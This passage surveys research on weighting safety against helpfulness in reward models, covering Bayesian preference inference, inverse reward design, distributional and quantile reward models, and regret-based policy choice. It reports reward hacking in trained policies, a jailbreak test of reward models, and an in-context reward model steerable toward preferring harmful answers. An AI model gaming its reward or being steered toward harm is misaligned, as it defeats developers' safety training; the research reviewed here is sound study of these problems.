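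The posterior has no simple formula, so BPM uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, an algorithm that draws combinations of weights and temperature in proportion to their posterior probability. It keeps 8,000 draws. Their average is the posterior mean, which has the smallest expected squared error of any single estimate. Shen and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by dividing the weights' average posterior standard deviation by their average prior standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means the spread hasn't changed. In the example above, the first choice lowers the ratio to 0.89.

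The comparison that left the posterior unchanged is a simple case of a general result in the paper. Because the weights sum to one, L weights can vary in only L − 1 independent directions. Each comparison gives direct evidence about at most one direction, so ten comparisons with 29 objectives leave at least 18 of the 28 directions without direct evidence. If the other directions are held fixed, the posterior in these directions has the same shape as the prior. More comparisons help with these directions only if their responses differ in new ways. With only safety and helpfulness, the weights vary in one direction, so a single pair that involves a trade-off gives some evidence about it.

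Shen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited independent comparisons that cover every direction, the posterior narrows to a single weight vector. This happens even if people don't choose as the model assumes, provided that some finite temperature and weight vector fit best, so a narrow posterior doesn't show that the model is right. If the model is wrong, the posterior settles on the vector that best predicts choices between the pairs in the dataset, and a different set of pairs could lead to a different vector.

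### How well the inferred weights worked

Shen and colleagues tested BPM on image captions, short stories and summaries of radiology reports. For each task they used reinforcement learning to train a library of experts, one per reward, starting from a small open-weight model. The libraries had 21 experts for captions, 16 for stories and 29 for summaries. The rewards included standard measures of text similarity, clinical accuracy, readability and prose style.

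The users were mostly language models playing personas, with six personas for summaries, six for captions and seven for stories. One persona was an emergency clinician who wanted the most urgent conclusion first and as briefly as possible, and another was a ward clinician who minded missing information more than length. Each persona compared pairs of responses from the experts and various merged models, and saw every pair in both orders. Shen and colleagues kept only the choices that were the same both times, and gave BPM 100 or 500 of them. The same persona then judged the finished model on new inputs.

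The table shows how often personas preferred BPM's model to each alternative, as a percentage of the comparisons with a clear winner. The equal merge gives every expert the same weight. Ridge regression and maximum likelihood infer weights from the same choices but return only a point estimate. Maximum likelihood uses BPM's choice model without the priors. Spectral Souping, which Shen and colleagues adapted for this test, allows negative weights. DPO trains a separate model for each persona.

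| BPM against | Summaries, 100 choices | Summaries, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| Ridge regression | 74.9 | 84.1 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Maximum likelihood | 28.4 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3 | 50.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
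| DPO | 37.9 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

BPM clearly beat the equal merge, so the choices supplied useful weights. The margins are smaller when unclear verdicts count as half a win. Counted that way, BPM with 500 choices scored 74.0% against the equal merge for summaries, 73.9% for captions and 66.4% for stories.

But personas preferred the maximum-likelihood model to the BPM model in all six cases. The priors and the averaging did make the weights more stable. Shen and colleagues fitted each persona three times, on different samples of its choices, and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights, for a maximum of 2. With 25 choices on summaries, the average total was 1.00 for maximum likelihood and 0.11 for BPM. BPM's total rose to 0.47 with 100 choices, then fell to 0.24 with 500. Its early stability probably came from the prior, which kept every estimate close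 to equal weights until there was enough data to move it.

Unlike a point estimate, BPM's posterior has a spread that represents uncertainty, but there is little evidence that this spread is useful. Shen and colleagues drew weights and temperatures from BPM's prior, simulated choices from its model, and checked how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value of each weight divided by the temperature. The intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. Intervals from the prior alone, which ignored the choices, contained them 89.8% and 89.9% of the time and were slightly narrower. Results near 90% are expected, because correctly computed 90% Bayesian intervals contain the true value 90% of the time on average when the prior and the model are true. The test therefore shows that the computation works, and that 10 or 25 choices did little to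 narrow the intervals.

Fitting with the wrong prior, a Dirichlet parameter twice the true one, reduced the intervals' coverage for the weights to between 71% and 77%. Even 100 choices didn't restore it.

The only evidence from people comes from one of the researchers, who judged captions first as an editor of children's picture books and then as a magazine editor. As the picture-book editor, the researcher preferred the model fitted to the picture-book editor's choices 89 times, the magazine model 5 times, and neither 6 times. As the magazine editor, the researcher preferred the magazine model 93 times, the picture-book model 3 times, and neither 4 times. The researcher didn't know which model had written each caption but did know the hypothesis.

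Another experiment comes closer to the problem of setting w for training. Shen and colleagues used the weights inferred for each of the two clinicians to combine rewards, then trained a new summary model for each clinician with reinforcement learning. In comparisons with a clear verdict, the ward clinician preferred the new model to one trained with equal weights 98% of the time, and the emergency clinician did so 85% of the time. Neither clinician clearly preferred the new model to the merged model, which took less compute to make.

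None of the tasks set safety against helpfulness. The nearest conflict was between completeness and brevity in the radiology summaries, where an omission could harm a patient. Applying BPM to w would be simpler in one respect, because it would infer one number instead of 28. However, it would need choices that trade safety against helpfulness, and these may be scarce. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and rated each for harmlessness. They rated the chosen answer less harmless than the other in 4.0% of 5,162 votes and equally harmless in 42%. Votes between equally harmless answers can show how consistently clinicians follow other qualities, but they involve no trade-off with safety.

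### Choosing which comparison to ask for

A developer who can choose the comparisons can pick informative ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from human preferences, selects each new question by its mutual information with the weights. Mutual information measures how much the answer will reduce uncertainty about the weights on average, in bits. A question scores well if different plausible weights predict different answers, each with some confidence.

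For the household-cleaner prompt, with the three weights equally likely and a temperature of 0.2, comparing the refusal with the full answer gives the most information, 0.42 bits on average. This is because a labeller with w = 0.2 picks the refusal only 6% of the time, while one with w = 0.8 picks it 91% of the time. Comparing B with C gives 0.20 bits, comparing B with A gives 0.10, and comparing the pair whose scores differ equally on both objectives gives none.

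The calculation takes the scores as given and assumes that people attend to every difference between the responses. *Asking Smarter Questions* relaxes the assumption about attention by modeling separately how much each feature of each question influences the answer. The robot can then direct a person's attention to the features whose weights are most uncertain.

### The developer's own weight as evidence

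Developers often set weights by hand, trying values until the model behaves well on test prompts. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating such a choice as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the situations in which the designer tested it. They assume that designers tend to pick weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In their model, the probability of choosing weights ŵ when the true weights are w* is proportional to

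exp(κ × average true reward of the behaviour that ŵ produces in training),

where a larger κ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights. If two sets of true weights rank the possible training behaviours in the same way and by the same margins, the designer's choice can't distinguish them.

Suppose a developer settles on w = 0.5 after testing only the household-cleaner prompt, with a model that always gives the top-scoring response. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.71 would also have produced the limited answer. If the developer never makes mistakes and all weights were equally likely beforehand, the posterior is flat over that range. On a new prompt where the safer response wins only when w is above 0.6, using w = 0.5 selects the more helpful response. The posterior gives that response a 64% chance of being what the developer wants and the safer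 one 36%. If the developer had tested only recipe requests on which w made no difference, the posterior would equal the prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. A designer tests a robot on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and gives it weights that make it head for a target and prefer dirt to grass. The new maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer never considered. In the simplest version, the robot can recognise lava, but every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior treats that weight as unknown. The robot samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava. A robot that takes the designer's weights literally may drive straight through the lava.

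The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on the output of a terrain classifier. That output is a non-linear function of the measurements, which made it harder to find weights on the measurements that produced the same behaviour as the designer's reward. Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid good ones too, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important.

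Testing in more situations narrows the posterior. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up paper, the designer picks separate weights for each environment instead of searching for one set that works everywhere. The method treats each choice as independent evidence about the same true weights. If the model behaved well on medical prompts for any w between 0.4 and 0.71, and on security prompts for any w between 0.6 and 0.9, only values between 0.6 and 0.71 would fit both. If the developer wanted different trade-offs in the two areas, there would be no single true weight, and the narrow range would be misleading.

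*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true rewards needn't have the same form as the rewards the designer can choose from. They could include an objective the designer left out, such as privacy alongside safety and helpfulness, as long as it's feasible to put a prior on them. But if a missing objective never affected behaviour in testing, the distribution over its weight will stay at the prior.

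### Inferring the objective of a trained model

The weight a developer enters may differ from the trade-off the trained model makes, because of the scales of the scores or the mix of data. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior over a trained model's objective from its responses. They trained versions of language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired a response from each original model with its trained version's response to the same prompt, and treated the trained version's response as the preferred one.

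Bou and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum of numerical features that a language model computes from the response, so it has many more weights than there are objectives. The prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. They update this distribution over five rounds of data using a Bradley-Terry likelihood, and each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior. To keep the computation manageable, they approximate the posterior by independent normal distributions.

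With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the posterior narrowed in every round and its predictions improved. Bou and colleagues then used the average inferred reward to train the original model again. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, meaning the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true classifier.

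The failure after the first round shows the danger of training on the mean of a posterior that is still wide. Deciding when a posterior is narrow enough is harder. Bou and colleagues measure its width by adding up the contributions of all the weights, but this total can shrink while one important combination of weights stays uncertain. Treating the weights as independent also tends to understate uncertainty when the data make them correlated. Bou and colleagues find that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989), but this is partly because they use a weighted sum, whose variance grows as the features move away from their average.

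Bou and colleagues studied only toxicity and left multiple objectives to future work, but in principle a model's behaviour can reveal w. In the earlier table for w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a model that began with equal probabilities for the three responses gave A 14% of the time, B 63% and C 23%. Under the best policy, the log-odds of B over C are (w − 0.4)/β, and those of B over A are (0.5 − 0.7w)/β. The observed values are about 1.0 and 1.5, and solving the two equations recovers w = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The KL penalty has the same role here as temperature in models of human choice. An auditor would need both scores for each response and the reference model's probabilities, and a real model only approximates the best policy.

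### Methods that return a single weight vector

Many methods estimate weights without any measure of uncertainty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, let the weights depend on the prompt, so that safety can count for more in one conversation than in another. They score the preferred response in each comparison with every reward model and turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. With two objectives and the method's temperature set to 1, the target weight on safety is

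σ(safety score − helpfulness score).

A small network learns to predict these target weights from the prompt alone. Its predictions then determine the combined reward during training, or serve as the default weights if a user doesn't specify any.

The reasoning is that a preferred response already balances the objectives well, but its scores measure how well it does on each objective rather than how much each one matters. If people prefer B, the target weight on safety is σ(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.55 whether they preferred it to the refusal or to the full answer, although these two preferences are opposite evidence about w. The target also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, so adding 5 to every safety score would raise it from 0.55 to 0.99.

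The method still did well in experiments. On a dialogue task, with every method set to equal weights at test time, its model scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness. A similar method that drew its training weights at random scored 0.34 and 2.00. General ability was tested on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The model with prompt-specific weights won 63.5% of comparisons with a fixed reference model, while the model with fixed equal weights won 44.2%. However, the equal-weight model was a weak baseline, since a model given ordinary fine-tuning on example answers won 48.5%.

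Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to show that prompt-specific weights come closer to the best policy than fixed ones. As printed, it gives a lower bound on how far each method falls short of that policy. The bound for prompt-specific weights shrinks as data accumulates, but the actual shortfall can be large even when its lower bound is small.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, weigh safety rules against each other, for example a rule on privacy against one on discrimination. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten such rules. Li and colleagues then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people had preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 in the two datasets. ENCORE therefore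 makes each rule's weight proportional to

exp(−entropy / 2).

A rule that gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33, while one that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61 and so gets about half as much weight.

On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly, ENCORE was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. The link between entropy and accuracy rests on only ten rules and may not hold for others. A rule that gave every response the same rating would get the largest weight but contribute nothing to any comparison. A rule that rated good responses 4 or 5 and bad ones 1 or 2, using each rating equally often, would be perfectly accurate despite its high entropy. Li and colleagues prove that training gives little weight to rules with maximum entropy, but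 the result depends on their defining such rules as ones that don't rate the better response higher.

ENCORE's weights measure how reliable a rule's ratings seem to be, not how much safety should count against helpfulness. Most of ENCORE's gain came from one set of prompts that a model shouldn't answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, where the reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal, accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 72.4%.

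## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

ENCORE, like most reward models, gives each response a single score. A reward model can instead output a distribution of scores. The distribution is narrow for a response that everyone rates alike and wide for one that looks good by one standard and bad by another. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that a single score ranks responses by their Borda count, call this distributional preference learning (DPL). DPL doesn't require a record of which standard each labeller applied.

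### How comparisons produce a spread

DPL has two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the response's score follows a normal distribution. A labeller's choice is modelled as a contest between one random score for each response, so the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the labeller preferred y₁, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Wide spreads make the prediction less certain: a gap of 1 between the means gives a 92% chance if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2.

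In the categorical version, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(y₁)·pⱼ(y₂)·c(i, j),

where c(i, j) is 1 if score i is higher than score j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can have two peaks.

A simulation in the same paper shows where the spread comes from. The options are numbers from 0 to 1, and everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the labellers value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. So 0.9 wins half of its comparisons with 0.1 and half with 0.7, although 0.7 always beats 0.1. No single score for 0.9 fits these results, but a wide distribution does, and DPL learned wide distributions for the options above 0.8. More labels would show the same 50-50 splits, so the spread remains with unlimited data, whereas a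 posterior over w narrows as informative choices accumulate.

The learned distribution may still differ from the true one, because both loss functions draw the two scores independently, whereas a real labeller applies the same standard to both responses. In the household-cleaner example, the refusal (A) scores 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while the full answer (C) scores 0.2 and 1.0. If half the labels are about safety, each response wins half of their comparisons. With independent draws from these distributions, A would win only 37.5% of the time, so training has to distort the distributions to match the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when DPL recovers the true distributions.

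### Measuring disagreement and avoiding it

For a whole dataset, DPL gives a measure of how much hidden context matters:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within each distribution).

It is 1 if every response has a definite score, and it falls as more of the variation comes from factors missing from the reward model's input. For an individual response, a developer can replace the mean with a low quantile. The 0.01 quantile is the score the response falls below 1% of the time, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ.

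The table applies this to the cleaner prompt, assuming that 30% of the labels are about safety and that the model learns the correct means and standard deviations.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal | 0.37 | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| B, limited answer | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| C, full answer | 0.76 | 0.37 | −0.09 |

Here r² is 0.21. The full answer has the highest mean, but the limited answer has by far the highest 0.01 quantile, because its safety and helpfulness scores are close together. A low quantile penalises any response whose two scores differ.

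That includes the refusal, which ranks last. Its low helpfulness widens its score distribution, just as low safety widens the full answer's, and the quantile is the same whichever standard produced the low scores. Using a low quantile therefore penalizes disagreement, which isn't always the same as penalizing harm.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, after GPT-3.5 relabelled half of them by the other standard. When GPT-3.5 used the original standard, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a reward model on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both.

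The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness alone and 0.77 on harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. DPL thus detected the conflict without explicit information about it. An r² value is hard to interpret without a baseline, though, because the categorical version had the same r² on harmlessness alone as the mean-and-variance version had on the mixture. Part of the difference between the versions may come from a small bonus for spreading out probability, which the researchers added to stabilise the categorical version's training.

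The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The researchers took 187 prompts that had jailbroken either ChatGPT or Claude but not both, and paired the jailbroken response with the safe one. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the jailbroken response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human labels on the ordinary helpfulness test set.

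| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
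| Categorical, using the 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the jailbroken article a higher mean score than the refusal but a much wider spread, so the refusal scored higher at the 0.01 quantile.

Using the distribution's mean was worse than using a standard reward model, so the benefit came entirely from using the quantile. The number of preferred jailbroken responses fell from 47 with the standard model to 25 with the categorical version. It fell only to 38 with the mean-and-variance version, and that drop could be due to chance.

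Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing pairs of responses but did not train a policy. Training one would be a harder test, because a policy trained to raise the 0.01 quantile of the predicted scores may find harmful responses for which the reward model mistakenly predicts a narrow spread.

### Why comparisons do not fix the mean and variance

The main objection to DPL is that different means and variances can fit the same comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for the mean-and-variance version. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. In the Bradley-Terry model, only adding a constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the noise has a fixed size.

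Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change which of two responses has the higher 0.01 quantile, because it changes both quantiles in the same way. Stretching does matter in training, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Shifting can also distort r², because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every mean on half the prompts would fit the labels equally well but push r² towards 1.

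A more serious problem arises when the data has only one pair of responses per prompt, as HH-RLHF does. Suppose 69% of labellers would prefer the first response. This is consistent with a gap of 0.5 between the means and a combined standard deviation of 1, but almost all of that spread could come from either response. Whichever response it comes from has the lower 0.01 quantile. The reward model can determine which one that is only by generalising from other prompts.

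Comparisons with more responses would help estimate the spreads. On the cleaner prompt with half the labels about safety, A, B and C each win half of their comparisons with the others, so equal means fit the results regardless of the three spreads. If we add a weak response that scores 0.3 on both qualities, B always beats it, while A and C beat it only half the time. This suggests that A and C have much wider spreads than B.

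Fang and colleagues instead add labels on single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σ·z₁.

The pass rates at two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of a response's score. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passed the first only 69% of the time and the second still 50%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. Fang and colleagues train on comparisons and anchors together, and prove that under standard smoothness conditions the estimates converge to the true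 means and variances as both datasets grow.

They tested the method on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared the same responses. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B, with a range across the three sources of anchors they tried.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Mean and variance, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
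| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

Predicting a variance made little difference without anchors. Anchors didn't always help, though. On a second benchmark, one anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%.

Fang and colleagues also trained policies, which Siththaranjan and colleagues had not. They used reinforcement learning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and had a separate, larger reward model score its responses. The policy trained on the variance model without anchors soon scored worse, a sign of reward hacking, while the policies trained with anchors stayed stable. When Fang and colleagues instead used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, a lower quantile gave better picks on average.

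These results support the theory less clearly than they appear to. The proof assumes that anchors reflect the same varied opinions as the comparisons, but in the experiments the anchors came from thresholds on the scores of another reward model or a DeepSeek judge. Such a source may always give the same response the same label, in which case the fitted spread partly measures how hard that label is to predict, not how much people disagree. None of the baseline models received these labels, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model. The DeepSeek judges also combined ratings of several qualities in a weighted sum, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

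Using a low quantile as the reward penalises spread regardless of its cause, and even a correctly estimated spread doesn't show why labels differ. Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons can't distinguish firm disagreement from random choices or forced ties. Labellers who firmly disagree may also have understood the task differently, rather than hold different values.

### Learning the spread from ratings

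Reward models can also learn a distribution from ratings of single responses. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used such ratings to train an early quantile reward model on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, honesty and safety. For each attribute, the model predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, using features from a Llama 3 8B reward model.

Quantile regression penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 0.05 quantile, the penalty per point is 19 times as large for predicting too high as for predicting too low. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is therefore the score that only 5% of ratings fall below.

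A second network reads the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight, with the weights summing to one. The model's overall 0.05 quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' 0.05 quantiles, and likewise for the other 18. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles can hide a conflict between attributes that a mixture would show. Suppose every rater gives the full answer (C) 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness. With equal weights, every overall quantile is 0.6, so the distribution has no spread. A true mixture would put half its probability on 0.2 and half on 1.0. The model's spread reflects disagreement about each attribute but not uncertainty about the trade-off between them, because the model uses a single estimate of the weights.

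The quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. It scored slightly lower in the safety category, at 91.1 against 92.2. Dorka also trained two policies on HH-RLHF prompts, one on the mean score and one on a function that penalises low scores more heavily. The second policy's responses scored higher at the low quantiles and about the same on average. Dorka used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policies, so the result shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show that people would find fewer bad responses.

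*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on the distribution's shape. The model refines random noise step by step into a set of scores for a response, the way image generators refine noise into pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of possible scores, whose distribution can have several peaks.

They then compared the samples with repeated human ratings, which the other studies did not do. In one dataset with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, raters of the same response differed by at least 2 points in 43% of cases. The model's distribution tracked this disagreement, with separate peaks for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings, but it also had separate peaks for 38% of responses on which raters differed by at most 1 point. The model's predictions for helpfulness were closer to the human ratings than a fixed distribution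 that ignored the response. For correctness, the fixed distribution was closer on two of three measures.

Disagreement about harm was rarer. In MultiPref, where people compared pairs of responses, all the annotators gave the same harmlessness label in 87% of cases. This may only mean that few of the prompts involved any risk.

Wang and colleagues found the spread most useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. Discarding the 30% of harmlessness comparisons with the most overlap between the two score distributions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.5%. When the model had to choose a response every time, penalising spread improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. Their default score is a plain average over the same 19 attributes that Dorka used. Only one of these is specifically about safety, so the average implicitly gives safety a weight of about 0.05.

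### A reward model that adapts to examples

In the models above, training fixes the mix of standards. The in-context reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) lets the developer change the mix after training by supplying examples. Before scoring a new pair of responses, the model reads up to 32 comparisons that illustrate the desired standard. During training, these examples come from the same kind of data as the pair being scored, so the model learns to infer the standard from them.

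The model outputs a distribution over the probability that one response is preferred, instead of over each response's score. The distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. Its mean m follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and its concentration k measures confidence. If m is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 when k is 5 and 0.06 when k is 50. The loss is lower when the preferred response gets a high probability, and it includes a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution.

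This is uncertainty about which standard applies, so examples should reduce it, whereas DPL's spread remains no matter how many labels there are. Confidence did rise with the number of examples, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because the training loss divides the penalty by the number of examples, which favors higher confidence when there are more of them.

Hong and colleagues tested the model on SafeRLHF, where the task is to pick the safer of two responses. Accuracy rose from 68.9% with one example to 89.4% with 32. Three ordinary reward models scored between 87.2% and 89.8% without any examples, so the new model only matched them on the usual standard. When the researchers reversed all the labels, so that the more harmful response counted as correct, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 88.4%, while the ordinary models scored below 13%. The 34-point gain that Hong and colleagues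 highlight comes from this reversed test. The result shows that examples can strongly steer the model, even toward preferring harmful responses, and the researchers recommend restricting access to unsafe examples.

A second test mixed examples of answering harmless requests with examples of refusing harmful ones. As the share of harmless requests rose, the accuracy of the model based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from about 20% to 100% on prompts it should answer and fell from 100% to about 75% on prompts it should refuse. Hong and colleagues plot one accuracy against the other and summarise the curve by the area under it (its hypervolume), which is at most 1. Going from 4 to 32 examples increased the area by about 4%, to just over 0.98 for the better of two base models.

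The share of examples acts much like w, and the developer still has to choose it. An even mix may not correspond to w = 0.5. The test also provides little evidence about borderline prompts, because each prompt clearly called for either an answer or a refusal. A reward model that could reliably tell the two kinds apart would get everything right without any trade-off. Hong and colleagues used the model to train a policy, but only on mathematics problems.

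### What one distribution loses

A distribution of scores shows that standards conflict, but not which score came from which standard. Compare the full answer (C), which scores 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness, with a very cautious answer that scores 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness. If half the labels are for safety and half are for helpfulness, both answers score 0.2 half the time and 1.0 half the time. Their distributions are identical, so neither the mean nor any quantile can distinguish them. With separate scores and a safety weight of w = 0.8, the cautious answer gets 0.84 and the full answer gets 0.36.

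If the labels are unevenly divided, the two distributions differ, but the division acts as a weight that the developer can't change without retraining. The choice of quantile also acts as a weight. With 30% of the labels about safety, the full answer's true distribution has a 0.2 quantile of 0.2 and a 0.4 quantile of 1.0, so switching between these quantiles reverses the verdict on that answer. With separate scores, a developer can try any w after training the reward models, or set a minimum level of safety.

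Training a model to give separate scores requires a record of which standard each label reflects. HH-RLHF has this record, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use it to train two reward models and combine them. DPL is more useful when no such record exists, for example because labellers interpreted the same instructions differently. The two approaches can also be used together. The models built by Dorka and by Wang and colleagues predict a range of scores for each attribute before combining them, so a developer could set the weight on safety explicitly and still see where people disagree about how safe a response is.

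## Choosing one policy under uncertain weights: averages, penalties and regret

A developer who keeps separate scores for safety and helpfulness can express doubt about the weight w as a probability distribution, but often has to release a single model. The obvious rule is to average the combined reward over the possible weights and train the policy that maximizes that average. This rule uses only the mean of the distribution.

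### When only the mean weight matters

The combined reward is linear in w, so for a response with known scores

E[w·s + (1 − w)·h] = w̄·s + (1 − w̄)·h,

where w̄ is the mean weight. The KL penalty doesn't depend on w, so subtracting it changes nothing. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore exactly the one that training at w̄ would produce. Suppose one developer is certain that w is 0.38, while another thinks there is a 38% chance that only safety matters and a 62% chance that only helpfulness does. If both maximise expected reward, they train the same model.

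Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the expected reward over a posterior is equivalent to planning with the mean reward, so their Lavaland robot's caution depended on worst-case planning. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that methods that infer a posterior over rewards from demonstrations often optimise only the expected reward or the most probable one.

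The result fails for rules that aren't linear in the weight, such as the Chebyshev rule. It also requires uncertainty about w to be independent of uncertainty about the scores. Otherwise the expected reward includes the covariance between w and s − h. Outside these cases, uncertainty about w matters only if the developer is risk-averse, can learn more before training, or can choose the weight later.

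Suppose that w is 0.2 with probability 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.3, so its mean is 0.38. On the household-cleaner prompt, the limited answer (B) has a higher reward than the full answer (C) only when w is above 0.4. The mean is just below that threshold, so C has the higher expected reward, at 0.696 compared with 0.676 for B.

A developer who could learn the true weight before training would pick C if it was 0.2 and the refusal (A) if it was 0.8, for an expected reward of 0.834. Knowing the weight therefore adds 0.138 to the expected reward, about seven times the difference between B and C. Even seeing a labeller who holds the true weight and has a temperature of 0.2 choose once between A and C would raise the expected reward to 0.80. A developer who trains several models and picks one after learning the weight benefits in the same way.

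### Worst cases and regret

A risk-averse developer who must commit to one response now can use other rules. Under the worst-case rule, the developer chooses the response whose lowest reward across the possible weights is highest. Under another rule, the developer chooses the response whose largest regret across those weights is smallest, where regret is the reward lost at a given weight compared with the best response for that weight.

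| Response | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.8 | Expected reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.442 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| B, limited answer | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.676 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| C, full answer | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.696 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Both rules pick B by a wide margin, while the mean picks C by a narrow one. If the policy may randomise, it achieves the highest worst case by giving C, the full answer, 20% of the time and B otherwise, and the smallest maximum regret by giving C 23% of the time.

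Neither rule uses the probabilities. Both would still pick B if the chance that w is 0.8 fell from 30% to 1%, although C would then have a 99% chance of being the better choice. Maximising the average reward does use them, and switches to B once the chance that w is 0.8 exceeds one third. Minimising the average regret always picks the same policy as maximising the average reward, so it is not a compromise.

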